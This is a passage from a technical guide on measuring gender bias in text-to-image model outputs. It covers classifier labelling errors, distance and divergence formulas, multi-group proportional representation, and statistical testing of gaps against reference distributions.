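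Newer tests on generated faces give better results, but they use easy cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* used 1,832 faces from images whose prompts stated the gender, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace matched the stated gender for 99.7% of them, CLIP for 99.9% and DeepFace for 92.7%. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports perfect gender labels from FairFace and CLIP on its own curated set. Wei and colleagues found FairFace nearly perfect on generated faces with a stated gender and 97% accurate on real ones. An image model may produce more obviously feminine faces for "a woman" than for "an engineer", so accuracy on gender-neutral prompts could be lower.

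Girrbach and colleagues tested their labelling program, InternVL2-8B, on photographs. It correctly labelled 228 of 229 images showing one person, but this doesn't show how it handles the artefacts of generated pictures.

Gupta and Brown's check is much more limited. One of them looked at 50 generated images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, the 96% they report. With so few images, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The sample is also too small to show whether DeepFace is equally accurate for women and men. About a quarter of their images were labelled as women, so a random sample of 50 would contain only about 12 of these. If both errors were on women, the accuracy for women would be about 83%.

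### The effect of labelling errors

An auditor needs two accuracy figures to work out how errors change a share. Sensitivity is the proportion of images of women that the classifier labels as women, and specificity is the proportion of images of men that it labels as men. The observed share of women consists of the women labelled correctly plus the men mislabelled as women:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

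Suppose the classifier labels 96% of women and 96% of men correctly. If the true share of women is 50%, the errors cancel and the observed share is also 50%. If the true share is 8%, the observed share is 0.08 × 0.96 + 0.92 × 0.04 = 11.4%, because the classifier mislabels more men as women than women as men.

The pattern changes when a classifier is more accurate for one gender than the other. The last column below uses the accuracies Lyu and colleagues found for FairFace, 88.3% for women and 98.7% for men.

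| True share of women | Observed, 96% accuracy for both | Observed, FairFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| 87% | 84.0% | 77.0% |

If women and men are labelled with equal accuracy, labelling errors distort the comparison most when the reference is skewed. A model that matched a workforce of 8% women would appear to overrepresent them by 3.4 points, while one that matched an equal split would show no gap. With FairFace's accuracy, a model that matched the 87% share of women in nursing would appear to fall 10 points short, and even a balanced model would appear to show too few women.

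The formula can also be turned round to estimate the true share:

true = (observed − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed 11.4%, this gives (0.1136 − 0.04) ÷ 0.92, or 8%. The same calculation supports one of Gupta and Brown's main arguments, that errors could not plausibly explain why 76.4% of their images were labelled as men. The true share of women would still be far below half, at about 26% based on FairFace's accuracy, or about 19% based on DeepFace's 92.7% accuracy if that applied equally to both genders.

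The correction is less reliable for single occupations. DeepFace labelled none of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of programmers as women. If its accuracy is 96% for both genders, the formula gives a true share of women of −4.3%, which is impossible. DeepFace must have been more than 96% accurate at recognising the men in those images, so a single accuracy figure can't describe every occupation.

Teo and colleagues tested this kind of correction on images with human labels. Their method, CLEAM, averages the observed shares from 30 batches of 400 images and then applies the inverse formula. One test used faces from StyleGAN2, which generates faces without a text prompt. By the human labels, 64.2% of the faces were women. A classifier with 80.1% accuracy for women and 91.9% for men estimated the share of women at 53.2%, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.6%.

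CLIP labelled the Stable Diffusion images with 99.8% accuracy for women and 97.5% for men. Correcting its estimates reduced the average error across the four prompts from 5.75% of the true share to 0.44%. Even the uncorrected errors were small in percentage points. For "an individual", CLIP's uncorrected estimate was 20.3% instead of 18.6%, an error of 1.7 points, while changing the prompt to "a person" moved the share by 36 points.

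CLEAM also gives a confidence interval, but it treats the classifier's accuracy as known exactly, which is reasonable after testing on thousands of images but much less so after 50. The correction also doesn't account for missing images, which caused some of the largest errors in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. If a classifier is 99.7% accurate for both genders, as FairFace may be on clear faces, and the true share is 8%, the correction changes the estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. For such classifiers, checking which images were dropped is probably a better use of an auditor's time.

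### What two categories leave out

These accuracy figures measure agreement with a human viewer or with the gender stated in a prompt, not with anyone's identity. Wei and colleagues therefore describe faces as "male-coded" or "female-coded". Human viewers and classifiers may both rely on conventions about hair, make-up or clothing, so both may label a short-haired woman as a man. The setting can also influence the label, which is partly why Girrbach and colleagues cropped the picture around each person before labelling. A workshop in the background, for example, might make someone seem male.

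A classifier with two categories labels every androgynous face as a woman or a man, or marks it as unclear, and the auditor will probably discard the unclear ones. Girrbach and colleagues repeated their labelling with "nonbinary" as an added option. InternVL2-8B assigned that label to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, about six in every 100,000.

That figure does not measure how often the models depict non-binary people. The image models may rarely produce androgynous figures, or the labelling program may rarely choose the option, and Girrbach and colleagues think both are true. An auditor also can't use the "unclear" images as a substitute, because the images in the sample the researchers inspected were unclear for other reasons.

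Explicitly asking for a non-binary person can produce a stereotype. The 2022 study of demographic stereotypes found that DALL-E produced very similar-looking people for such prompts, and that adding "non-binary" to "a person in Ethiopia" brought in younger people and Western clothes, hairstyles and rainbows. A classifier trained to recognise that look would be detecting the stereotype, whereas human labellers can at least record what doesn't fit. Lyu and colleagues gave theirs an "others" category with space for a reason, which lets an auditor report ambiguous figures separately instead of labelling them male or female.

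## Computing the distance from the reference

Once the images have labels, an auditor has two sets of gender shares for each prompt, one from the images and one from the reference, and must calculate the distance between them. Researchers use many formulas for this, some of which discard the direction of the skew, work with only one reference, or can make a modest difference look enormous.

Two occupations from Gupta and Brown's audit illustrate these differences. The Stable Diffusion models they audited showed men in 97% to 100% of construction worker images and 82% to 99% of scientist images. The examples below use 100% for construction workers, whose workforce is 96% men, and 90% for scientists, whose workforce is 52% men.

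### Signed and absolute gaps

The signed gap subtracts the reference share of women from the generated share:

- Construction workers: 0 − 50 = **−50 points** against the uniform reference, and 0 − 4 = **−4 points** against the workforce.
- Scientists: 10 − 50 = **−40 points** against the uniform reference, and 10 − 48 = **−38 points** against the workforce.

Construction workers are further from an equal split, but scientists are much further from the workforce.

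In principle the signed gap runs from −100 to +100, but each reference narrows that range. Women make up 4% of construction workers in the reference, so the lowest possible gap for that occupation is −4. This looks small even though the images include no female construction workers at all. Dividing the share of women in the images by the reference share gives a different impression. Women appear at about a fifth of their real rate among scientists (10 ÷ 48) and at zero among construction workers (0 ÷ 4). Reporting both shares beside the gap lets readers see this difference.

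The sign is also easy to misread. Contreras writes that image generators showed 5.61 points fewer men in stereotypically female professions than the American workforce has. But the published averages are 22.5% men in the images and 17.0% in the workforce, so the images showed about 5.5 points more men. Contreras probably read a gap for women as a gap for men, a mistake that naming the gender every time prevents.

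The absolute gap ignores the direction of the skew. It ranges from 0 to 100 percentage points, or from 0 to 50 when the reference is an equal split. Gupta and Brown call the absolute gap from 50% a "stereotype score", which can mislead because a skew against the stereotype also raises the score. For example, 92% of hair stylists are women, but SDXL showed women in 31% of its hair stylist images, which gives a score of 19. A model that showed 69% women would get the same score.

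Two models with opposite skews can also have nearly the same absolute gap. Wei and colleagues asked eight models for a portrait of a person and compared the faces with the world population, which is 49.7% female. Proteus produced 3.0% women and SANA 95.1%, so their absolute gaps are 46.7 and 45.4 points.

### Total variation and squared error

Total variation distance combines the gaps for all categories into one number. If *p* is a category's generated share and *q* its reference share, both as fractions, then:

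total variation distance = ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all categories

The total variation distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 when the two distributions have no category in common. With two categories, it is the absolute gap in percentage points divided by 100, so the images of scientists are 0.38 from the workforce statistics. The distance is also the smallest fraction of images that would have to change category to match the reference. If a model shows half women and half men, and the reference gives a third each to women, men and non-binary people, the distance is 0.33 and a third of the images would have to change.

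Yamani and Baslyman (2024) include this distance in a framework for evaluating image generators. They compare with a uniform distribution by default but allow any other that the audit requires. Mean absolute deviation is a similar measure that averages the gaps instead of halving their sum. *BAFIS* (2026) describes it as a common way to measure bias as a difference from a uniform distribution and treats a lower score as less bias. By that standard, the images of construction workers show more bias than the images of scientists, although the construction workers are much closer to the real workforce.

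Other formulas square the gaps. The alignment error of Nizam and Davis adds the squared differences, and the Fairness Discrepancy in *FairGen* (2024) is the square root of such a sum. Both work with any target, and *FairGen* tests its method on an equal split and on 20% men and 80% women. Squaring makes small gaps look much smaller relative to large ones. Measured against the workforce, the gap in percentage points is 9.5 times as large for scientists as for construction workers, but the alignment error is about 90 times as large (0.289 compared with 0.003).

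*FairGen* averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels. A face with a 60% probability of being a woman adds 0.6 to the count of women. If many faces have probabilities close to 50%, this pulls the measured share of women towards one half and makes the model look more balanced.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory. It compares shares by dividing them instead of subtracting them:

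KL divergence = the sum of *p* × log₂(*p* ÷ *q*) over all categories

The result is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. For scientists compared with the workforce, the term for men is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.52) = 0.712 and the term for women is 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.48) = −0.226, which gives a total of 0.486. For construction workers, only the term for men contributes, and the result is log₂(1 ÷ 0.96) = 0.059. These values are in bits because the logarithm has base 2. Some authors use natural logarithms, which make every value about 31% smaller, so scores from two papers may not be comparable.

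If the reference gives a category a share of zero and even one image falls into it, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Official statistics, for example, put the share of women among American bricklayers at 0.0%. One woman in 100 generated images of bricklayers would then make the divergence infinite, and so would one man whom the classifier mislabelled as a woman.

The order of the two distributions also matters. Wei and colleagues put the world population first and divide by the model's shares. The scientists' divergence then rises from 0.486 to 0.675, and the construction workers' becomes infinite because the workforce includes women and the images do not. The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number is used. The construction workers' divergence is 0.16 with 0.1% women and 0.29 with 0.01%.

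Wei and colleagues also report Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids the problem. It measures the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then takes the mean. The order of the distributions no longer matters, and the score stays between 0 and 1 when the logarithm has base 2. Measured against the workforce, the score is 0.020 for construction workers and 0.135 for scientists. But it's harder to explain to a general reader than a gap in percentage points, and it has little advantage when there are only two categories.

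### Normalised entropy

Normalised entropy is the 0-to-1 measure of evenness that OpenAI reports for its image generator. It divides a distribution's entropy by the largest possible value:

normalised entropy = −(the sum of *p* × log₂ *p*) ÷ log₂(number of categories)

The construction workers score 0 because they are all in one category, and the scientists score 0.469. The formula has no input for a reference share. The reference is always an equal split, because only equal shares score 1.

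*T2ISafety* (2025) shows that when the reference is uniform, KL divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of the images. Dividing this difference by the maximum entropy gives a "normalised KL divergence" from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, subtract that score from 1 to get normalised entropy, so that higher numbers are better. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses another version, the effective number of groups, which is 1 for the construction workers and 1.38 for the scientists, out of a possible 2. An auditor who reports several of these scores repeats the same information.

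Bochernitsan and colleagues test their models on the prompt "The face of a nurse" and call a score of 1 maximum fairness. A model that matched the American nursing workforce, which is 87% women, would score 0.56, because the score doesn't take workforce statistics into account. Readers can't tell this from the word "fairness" alone.

Entropy also ignores direction. It is 0.469 whether 90% of the people are men or 90% are women. Comparing the entropy of the images with that of the workforce doesn't help, because images of construction workers that showed 96% women would have the same entropy as a workforce of 96% men.

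The entropy score also changes unevenly. It falls by only 0.03 when the share of men rises from 50% to 60%, but by 0.47 when the share rises from 90% to 100%. *HoloFair* (2026) chooses entropy for this reason, because it penalises models that produce almost exclusively one group. The same unevenness makes entropy poor at detecting a moderate skew.

### Relative amplification

Contreras also measures how much further the images are from an equal split than the workforce is, as a percentage:

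relative amplification = (*d*_M ÷ *d*_L − 1) × 100

Here *d*_M is the share of men in the images minus 50%, and *d*_L is the share of men in the labour data minus 50%. A result of 0% means that the images match the workforce, and −100% means that they show an equal split. This formula divides one distance from 50% by another, whereas Seshadri and colleagues' amplification score subtracts one from another.

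For construction workers the result is (50 ÷ 46 − 1) × 100 = **8.7%**. For scientists it is (40 ÷ 2 − 1) × 100 = **1,900%**. The second figure is so large mainly because the scientific workforce is only 2 points from an equal split. A model that showed men in 56% of its images of scientists, just 4 points above their share of the workforce, would still score 200%. For a workforce of exactly 50% men, the formula divides by zero.

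The result is also confusing when the majority gender switches. For SDXL's hair stylists, *d*_M is +19 and *d*_L is −42, which gives −145%. A reader would take this for a large reduction in bias, but the model generated mostly men for an occupation that is 92% women.

Contreras avoids the worst of this problem by applying the formula to averages over 25 stereotyped professions, where the workforce is more than 30 points from an equal split. On that basis, Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated the American imbalance by 43.8%, while Amazon's Nova Canvas reduced it by 58.5%. Contreras was right to leave out the professions without a strong stereotype, whose images showed 68.3% men. For those, the formula would give about −7,700% against the American average of 49.8% and about +565% against the global average of 52.8%, so a 3-point change in the reference would flip the sign of the result.

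The table gives the results of all these formulas for the two occupations.

| Formula | Construction workers, uniform | Construction workers, workforce | Scientists, uniform | Scientists, workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap for women (points) | −50 | −4 | −40 | −38 |
| Absolute gap (points) | 50 | 4 | 40 | 38 |
| Total variation distance | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Squared error | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.320 | 0.289 |
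| KL divergence, images from reference (bits) | 1.000 | 0.059 | 0.531 | 0.486 |
| KL divergence, reference from images (bits) | Infinite | Infinite | 0.737 | 0.675 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.311 | 0.020 | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| Normalised entropy | 0 | Not available | 0.469 | Not available |
| Relative amplification | Not available | 8.7% | Not available | 1,900% |

Apart from the infinite values, every formula that uses the workforce puts the scientists further from it than the construction workers. The scientists' distance is about 8 times as large by KL divergence, 9.5 times by the absolute gap and more than 200 times by relative amplification. A score twice as high therefore doesn't mean twice the skew unless the formula is linear in percentage points.

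### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

A model's share of women can look acceptable even when it produces too few women from a particular group. FLUX-Schnell, one of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, produced 36% women and 8.8% Black people, but only 1.9% young Black women. They calculated an expected share of 5.3% by multiplying the world's shares of young people, women and Black people, which assumes that the three are independent. The average over all eight models was 1.3%, about a quarter of the expected share.

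Multi-Group Proportional Representation, or MPR, looks for such gaps. Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, developed it for image search. In one of their tests, an ordinary search of a face dataset returned 21.2% Indian men and 2.8% Indian women on average. A search that also minimised MPR returned 11.8% and 8.2%. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted the measure to image generators. It works in five steps:

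1. Generate images for a prompt and label each person's attributes, such as gender, age and race.
2. Choose a reference and express it as a sample of people with the same labels.
3. Choose the groups to check. Each group is a function that gives every person a number, for example 1 for a woman over 40 and 0 for anyone else.
4. For each function, subtract its average in the reference from its average in the images, and drop the sign.
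5. Report the largest difference.

With gender as the only attribute, MPR is the absolute gap between the share of women in the images and their share in the reference. The function assigns 1 to women and 0 to men, so its average is the share of women. The gap is |0.10 − 0.48| = 0.38 for the scientists and |0 − 0.04| = 0.04 for the construction workers. Checking men as a second group gives the same numbers. For an audit of only women and men, MPR therefore adds nothing to the signed difference, and it drops the sign, which shows whether women are under- or overrepresented.

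With several attributes, the auditor can define the groups with decision trees, which sort people by yes-or-no questions. A tree with one question might separate men from women, and a tree with three might pick out older Black men. Jung and colleagues prove that for trees of depth k, MPR is twice the largest total variation distance over any set of k attributes. The factor of two appears because they assign people +1 or −1 in the proof instead of 1 or 0. On that scale the scientists score 0.76 instead of 0.38, so a reader needs to know which scale a paper uses.

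### Choosing a reference for MPR

The reference can be different for every prompt. Jung and colleagues use the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament. A set of images showing only men has an MPR of 0.5 when compared with an equal split, but 0 when compared with the tournament's players. The second result is the right one because the prompt has a factual answer.

Few sources give the joint shares of gender, age and race for a particular prompt, so Jung and colleagues suggest substitutes such as FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced across the three attributes, or a sample of people drawn to match census or labour statistics. As in a simpler audit, the result depends on this choice. Images showing only male construction workers would be about 50 points from FairFace, which is close to a uniform reference, but about 4 points from a sample drawn from labour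 data.

Oesterling and colleagues propose fitting the reference to a prompt another way, by searching a balanced dataset such as FairFace for the pictures that best match the prompt. This method is doubtful for occupations because FairFace's labels don't include jobs, and the search model's stereotypes can shape the reference, as they can in CLIP searches of LAION. Oesterling and colleagues warn that any bias in the reference carries over into the result, and recommend choosing the reference with the people it affects.

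### Experiments with MPR

Jung and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 (both from 2022) and SDXL (from 2023). They generated 1,000 images for each experiment and used FairFace as the reference unless they say otherwise.

For the prompt "CEO", one study compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with versions corrected using other researchers' methods. Three of the methods, which targeted gender, reduced the gap between women and men but did much worse when the score also included age and race. On that combined score, one of them, UCE, did worse than the uncorrected model. A developer who tests only the attribute a correction targets could miss this.

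The tests also covered six words that describe people, including "attractive", "poor" and "terrorist". For "terrorist", the MPR of Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 0.48 with one question and 0.79 with three. The questions in the best-fitting tree, which show where the skew lies, were about men, Indian people and Middle Eastern people. Four other image models did no better overall than SDXL. However, these results depend on labels from classifiers that were 98% accurate for gender but only 77% for race.

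For "a person with a disability", the reference came from US health statistics on race and type of disability. The models showed too many wheelchair users, with scores between 0.50 and 0.55 for one question. Adding race raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.61.

Another experiment prompted for images of a programmer of the ENIAC, an early electronic computer that six women programmed. The reference was the top 100 Google image results.

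| Model | MPR against an equal split | MPR against Google images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| The same model with Fair Diffusion, a correction for gender | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The correction produced a nearly equal split, which is still wrong for this prompt. Jung and colleagues also describe the reference inconsistently, as mostly women in one place and solely women in another. The two scores in each row differ by 0.29, so women made up at most about 79% of the reference. If it had contained only women, the difference would have been at least 0.50. A test of historical accuracy should use a reference set to 100% women rather than search engine results.

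Jung and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to lower its MPR on a set of occupations including nurse, chef and taxi driver. The gender score fell from 1.18 to 0.08, and the score for gender, age and race together fell from 1.89 to 0.25. A measure of how well the images fit their prompts barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.30. Fair Diffusion lowered the gender score to 0.27 but the combined score only to 1.32. These scores are useful for comparing the methods with each other, but they can't be converted into percentage points, because the original 1.18 is above 1, the largest possible gender gap from an equal split even on the doubled scale.

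Looking at more groups also takes more images. The labels in these experiments allow 28 combinations of gender, age and race, so a batch of 100 images has fewer than four per combination on average. MPR is the largest of many differences, and in a small batch that difference may be due to chance. In a test with the "CEO" prompt, MPR's error grew with deeper trees and shrank with more images.

When a gender audit uses two categories, readers can calculate every other score in this section from the signed gap and the reference share. An auditor who publishes both numbers lets them use whichever formula they prefer.

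| Formula | Keeps the direction of the skew | Accepts any reference | Extends beyond two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one gap per category |
| Absolute gap | No | Yes | Yes, with one gap per category |
| Total variation distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Squared error | No | Yes | Yes |
| KL divergence | No | Only if no share in the divisor is zero for a group that appears in the other distribution | Yes |
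| Jensen-Shannon divergence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised entropy | No | No, uniform only | Yes |
| Relative amplification | Only whether the images lean the same way as the workforce | Any except an equal split | No |
| MPR | No | Yes | Yes, including combinations of attributes |

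## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

A model that shows women in half of its images in the long run will still produce some batches of 100 with 44 women and others with 57, so part of any measured gap may be chance. The reference affects how much of the gap chance can explain, because a count that is ordinary under one reference can be almost impossible under another.

### The reference inside the test

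Suppose 24 of a model's 100 images of programmers show a woman. The usual check is an exact binomial test, which treats each image as an independent draw with a fixed probability of showing a woman. The auditor sets that probability to the reference share of women and calculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as unusual as the observed one.

- Against the uniform reference of 50%, the gap is −26 points and p = 0.0000002. Chance would almost never produce this result.
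- Against a workforce reference of 22%, the gap is +2 points and p = 0.63. Chance would produce a result this unusual in most batches.

By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. Only the first result meets this threshold, so "the skew was significant" means little unless the auditor names the reference. The choice of reference also matters for actual AI-generated images. Women appeared in 13 of GPT-image-1's 20 nurse images, which is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.26) but is significantly different from the workforce share of 87% (p = 0.01).

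Contreras tested three groups of professions against 50%, and all three p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. In the stereotypically male group, 93.0% of the images showed men. That is clearly not an even split, but the American workforce in those professions is also uneven, at about 81% men. To find out whether the models exaggerate the real imbalance, an auditor would have to test against 81%.

### Intervals and sample sizes

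A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample of images estimates the generated share. The textbook 95% interval is the share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of images). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models and found that this formula makes intervals too narrow. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

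The formula also fails completely when every image shows the same gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced no women in 100 images of programmers, for which the textbook interval is 0% plus or minus nothing. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For an observed share *p* (as a fraction), *n* images and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

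The table gives Wilson intervals for three batch sizes. The last column shows the gap from 50% that a test would detect in about 80% of audits.

| Images | Interval if 50% show women | Interval if 25% show women | Interval if none show women | Detectable gap from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.9% to 70.1% | 11.2% to 46.9% | 0% to 16.1% | 30 points |
| 100 | 40.4% to 59.6% | 17.5% to 34.3% | 0% to 3.7% | 14 points |
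| 200 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 19.5% to 31.4% | 0% to 1.9% | 10 points |

Subtracting the reference share from both ends of the interval for the observed share gives an interval for the signed gap. For 24 women in 100 images, the share is between 16.7% and 33.2%. The gap is therefore between −33.3 and −16.8 points against an equal split, and between −5.3 and +11.2 points against a 22% workforce. These intervals account only for random variation in the sample of images, not for labelling errors.

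Small gaps need far more images than most audits generate. To detect a true share *p* against a reference *q* in 80% of audits, the approximate number of images is:

*n* = ((1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − *q*))²

Detecting a 5-point gap from an equal split requires about 780 images per occupation, and detecting a 10-point gap requires about 190. With only 100 images, an auditor would detect a 5-point gap about one time in seven. When the reference is 22%, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 510 images if the true share is 17% and about 560 if it is 27%.

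### Showing that a model is close to its reference

If a model shows 9 women in 20 images, the test against 50% gives p = 0.82. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from 26% to 66%, so this result isn't evidence of balance. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating a high p-value as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A high p-value can mean that the gap is negligible or that the sample is too small to reveal it.

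An equivalence test can tell these apart. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a version made of two one-sided tests:

1. Before generating images, choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter, such as 10 points either way.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true gap of −10 points or lower.
3. Test whether they rule out a true gap of +10 points or higher.
4. Conclude that the model is practically equivalent to the reference only if both tests are significant.

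The auditor can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. Combining this check with an ordinary test against 50% gives four possible outcomes.

| Result | p-value against 50% | 90% interval | Conclusion with bounds of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 women in 100 | 0.0000002 | 17.7% to 31.7% | Different from 50% |
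| 50 women in 100 | 1.00 | 41.9% to 58.1% | Equivalent to 50% |
| 460 women in 1,000 | 0.01 | 43.4% to 48.6% | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 9 women in 20 | 0.82 | 28.4% to 62.8% | Undecided |

The programmer result also does not show a match with the workforce. To show a match within 5 points of 22%, the whole interval would have to fall between 17% and 27%, but it extends past 31%.

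Showing that a model is balanced takes many images. With 100 images and bounds of 10 points either side of 50%, a model passes only if 49, 50 or 51 of the images show women, so a perfectly balanced model would fail about three times in four. Lakens's sample-size formula, adapted to a single proportion, gives about 210 images for such a model to have an 80% chance of passing, and about 860 if the bounds are 5 points.

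There is no universal rule for choosing the bounds, and wide bounds make the test easy to pass. Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state and justify the bounds they use. For MPR, Jung and colleagues suggest a similar but one-sided test of whether a model's score is below a threshold that policymakers might set.

### Testing many occupations at once

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) covers DALL-E 3, Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade, all from 2023 or 2024. It reports 50 images per model for each of 30 professions, and tests the gender split for each model and profession against a 1:1 ratio. Stable Cascade generated buildings for the architect prompt, which leaves 119 tests, of which 110 are significant in the published table.

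The p-values in that table fit 100 images per test, not 50. For example, 0.021, which appears twice, is the result for 62 images out of 100, while 31 out of 50 would give 0.119. Some published percentages, such as 73% women among DALL-E 3's pilots, are also impossible with exactly 50 images. The study may have used more images than it states, or treated percentages as counts. If there were only 50 images per test, at least five of the 110 results would no longer be significant. The main finding would still hold, because the images for many professions showed almost only one gender.

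The study also calculates the probability of getting exactly equal numbers of women and men, which is below 10% for every model and profession. It presents this as a sign that a 1:1 ratio is highly unlikely with current models. But the probability would be low even for a perfectly balanced model, which would produce exactly 50 women in 100 images only 8% of the time and exactly 25 in 50 only 11% of the time.

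With 119 tests at the 5% level, an auditor should expect up to six significant results even if every model were balanced. Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 119, the next with 0.05 ÷ 118 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the last p-value in the list that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank ÷ 119, and accepts everything up to that point. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the accepted results.

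The study applies neither correction. If we take its p-values as printed, 103 of the 110 results would remain significant under Holm's method and all 110 would under Benjamini-Hochberg, so the correction matters less here than the uncertainty about the number of images.

An auditor also has to decide which tests to count when correcting for multiple comparisons. Gupta and Brown apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the ten tests they report, but they also judge 80 combinations of occupation and model by whether the share of men is within 9.8 points of 50%. If all 80 were balanced, four or five would fall outside that range by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison, not just those a user might prefer to report. This is essential in a very large audit. Girrbach and colleagues ran 3,217 prompts on five models, and testing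 each combination against 50% could give about 800 false alarms.

### Absolute gaps in small samples

If a model is balanced, its signed gap averages zero over many batches because positive and negative errors cancel. Its absolute gap ignores the sign, so the errors don't cancel, and it averages about 40 ÷ √*n* points for batches of *n* images. The exact averages are 8.8 points for 20 images, 4.0 for 100 and 2.8 for 200.

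Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that two ways of measuring how much a model's performance differs between groups of people, variances and averages of absolute deviations, are too high on average in small samples. A model tested with 20 images per occupation will therefore tend to look more skewed than an identical model tested with 100. Averaging over many occupations doesn't remove this bias, because each absolute gap is biased in the same direction.

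The problem grows with the number of categories. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the colours that pairs of image models give to objects, using 11 colour categories. In simulations with 64 images per model and no real difference between the models, the total variation distance averaged 0.197, and a test based on it wrongly found a difference 98% of the time. Subtracting the distance expected between two batches from the same model cut the average to 0.008, but the test still wrongly found a difference 56% of the time.

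A different method reduced false alarms to 5.2%. It uses half of the images to learn which categories rise and fall, then measures the change in those directions on the other half. A gender audit with two categories can test the signed gap directly and report the absolute gap only as a description.

### Images that are not independent

Gupta and Brown generated 20 images from each of five prompts per occupation and treated them as 100 independent images, which gives their interval of about 9.8 points either way for a share near 50%. That interval is reasonable for those five prompts, provided the images are otherwise independent. But readers will probably take the result to apply to nurses in general, however a user words the request, and five prompts are a small sample of the possible wordings.

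One solution is to treat the share for each prompt as a single observation. Suppose the five shares have a standard deviation of 12 points, which is the average Gupta and Brown report for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The standard error of their mean is 12 ÷ √5, or 5.4 points. With only five observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 15 points either side of the mean.

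Survey researchers describe this loss of precision with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (images per prompt − 1)

Here *ρ* measures how similar images from the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other images and 1 if their labels are identical. If *ρ* is 0.05 and each prompt has 20 images, the design effect is 1.95, so 100 images give about as much precision as 51 independent ones. Spreading 100 images over 50 prompts, with two images each, raises that number to about 95, so using more prompt wordings improves precision without requiring more images.

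*ρ* varies. In Yin and colleagues' colour audit, it was 0.184 for images of the same object and 0.029 for images from the same template. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions share one passage.

Standard corrections for clustering need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. More images per prompt don't make up for too few prompts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audited two commercial models with 3,200 images from four neutral prompts. If the true standard deviation of results between wordings is 8 points, the average over four prompts has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many images each prompt produces.

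Images made from the same seed may also not be independent. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for every prompt, occupation and model. If a seed tends to give the same gender whatever the wording, the 100 images contain less information than 100 images with different seeds. If the seed alone decided the gender, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the interval would be about 22 points either way. An auditor can avoid this by using new seeds for each prompt.

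Shared seeds can help when comparing two models, because part of the chance variation cancels. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. If each model's interval is 9.8 points either way, the interval for the difference is 13.9 points with no correlation and 9.8 with a correlation of 0.5. The same seed may mean little to models with different designs, so the auditor should measure the correlation.

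Scores based on a single seed per prompt are also unreliable. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests image models for stereotypes, scores from one seed had a correlation of only 0.62 with scores from another. The paper recommends using at least three seeds. The average of three has a reliability of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the choice of seed adds no noise.

### Noise in measures of prompt sensitivity

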